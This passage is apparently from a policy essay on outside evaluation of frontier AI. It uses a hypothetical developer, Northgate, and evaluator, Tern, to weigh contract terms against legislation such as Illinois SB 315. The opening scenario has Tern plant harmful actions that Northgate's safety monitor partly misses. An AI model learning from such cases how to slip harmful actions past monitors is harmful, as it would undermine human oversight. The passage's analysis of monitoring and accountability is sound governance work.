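Suppose in the ninth month Tern secretly plants harmful actions in Northgate's systems, with the committee's permission, and the company's monitor misses a third of them. Northgate plans to launch a new model in three weeks. If its managers lock Tern out that afternoon, both sides have to publish a notice by the following week, and the money stays in the fund. Tern will already have had the chance to send its findings to the committee, and it can publish them after the comment period. But it can't check whether Northgate has repaired the monitor, and an arbitrator probably won't rule until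 after the launch.

Now suppose Northgate complies fully. It waits, and the committee meets and concludes that the monitor is good enough because other safeguards would catch most of what it misses. Northgate publishes this answer and launches on time. Tern still thinks the model is too dangerous, but it has received everything it was promised.

Northgate could go further and promise not to release any model without Tern's approval. Its directors might worry about handing such an important decision to outsiders, and Tern might not want the responsibility. Even if both agreed, Tern's power would depend on Northgate's consent, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor without the plant operator's consent. Northgate could also decline to renew the promise when the two years were up.

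The contract also doesn't bind Northgate's competitors. A developer that doesn't sign has no duty to give Tern access, notice or a reply, and developers have less reason to sign if they have more to hide.

Only legislation can close that gap, and Illinois has made a start with SB 315, which GovAI lists among the legal requirements for outside evaluation. It requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance with the section that requires a safety framework. This goes further than California's law. But a duty to hire an auditor doesn't by itself secure private interviews or a fixed term, and a developer can look for the auditor who asks for the least. A legislature could prevent this by making terms like Northgate's the legal minimum.
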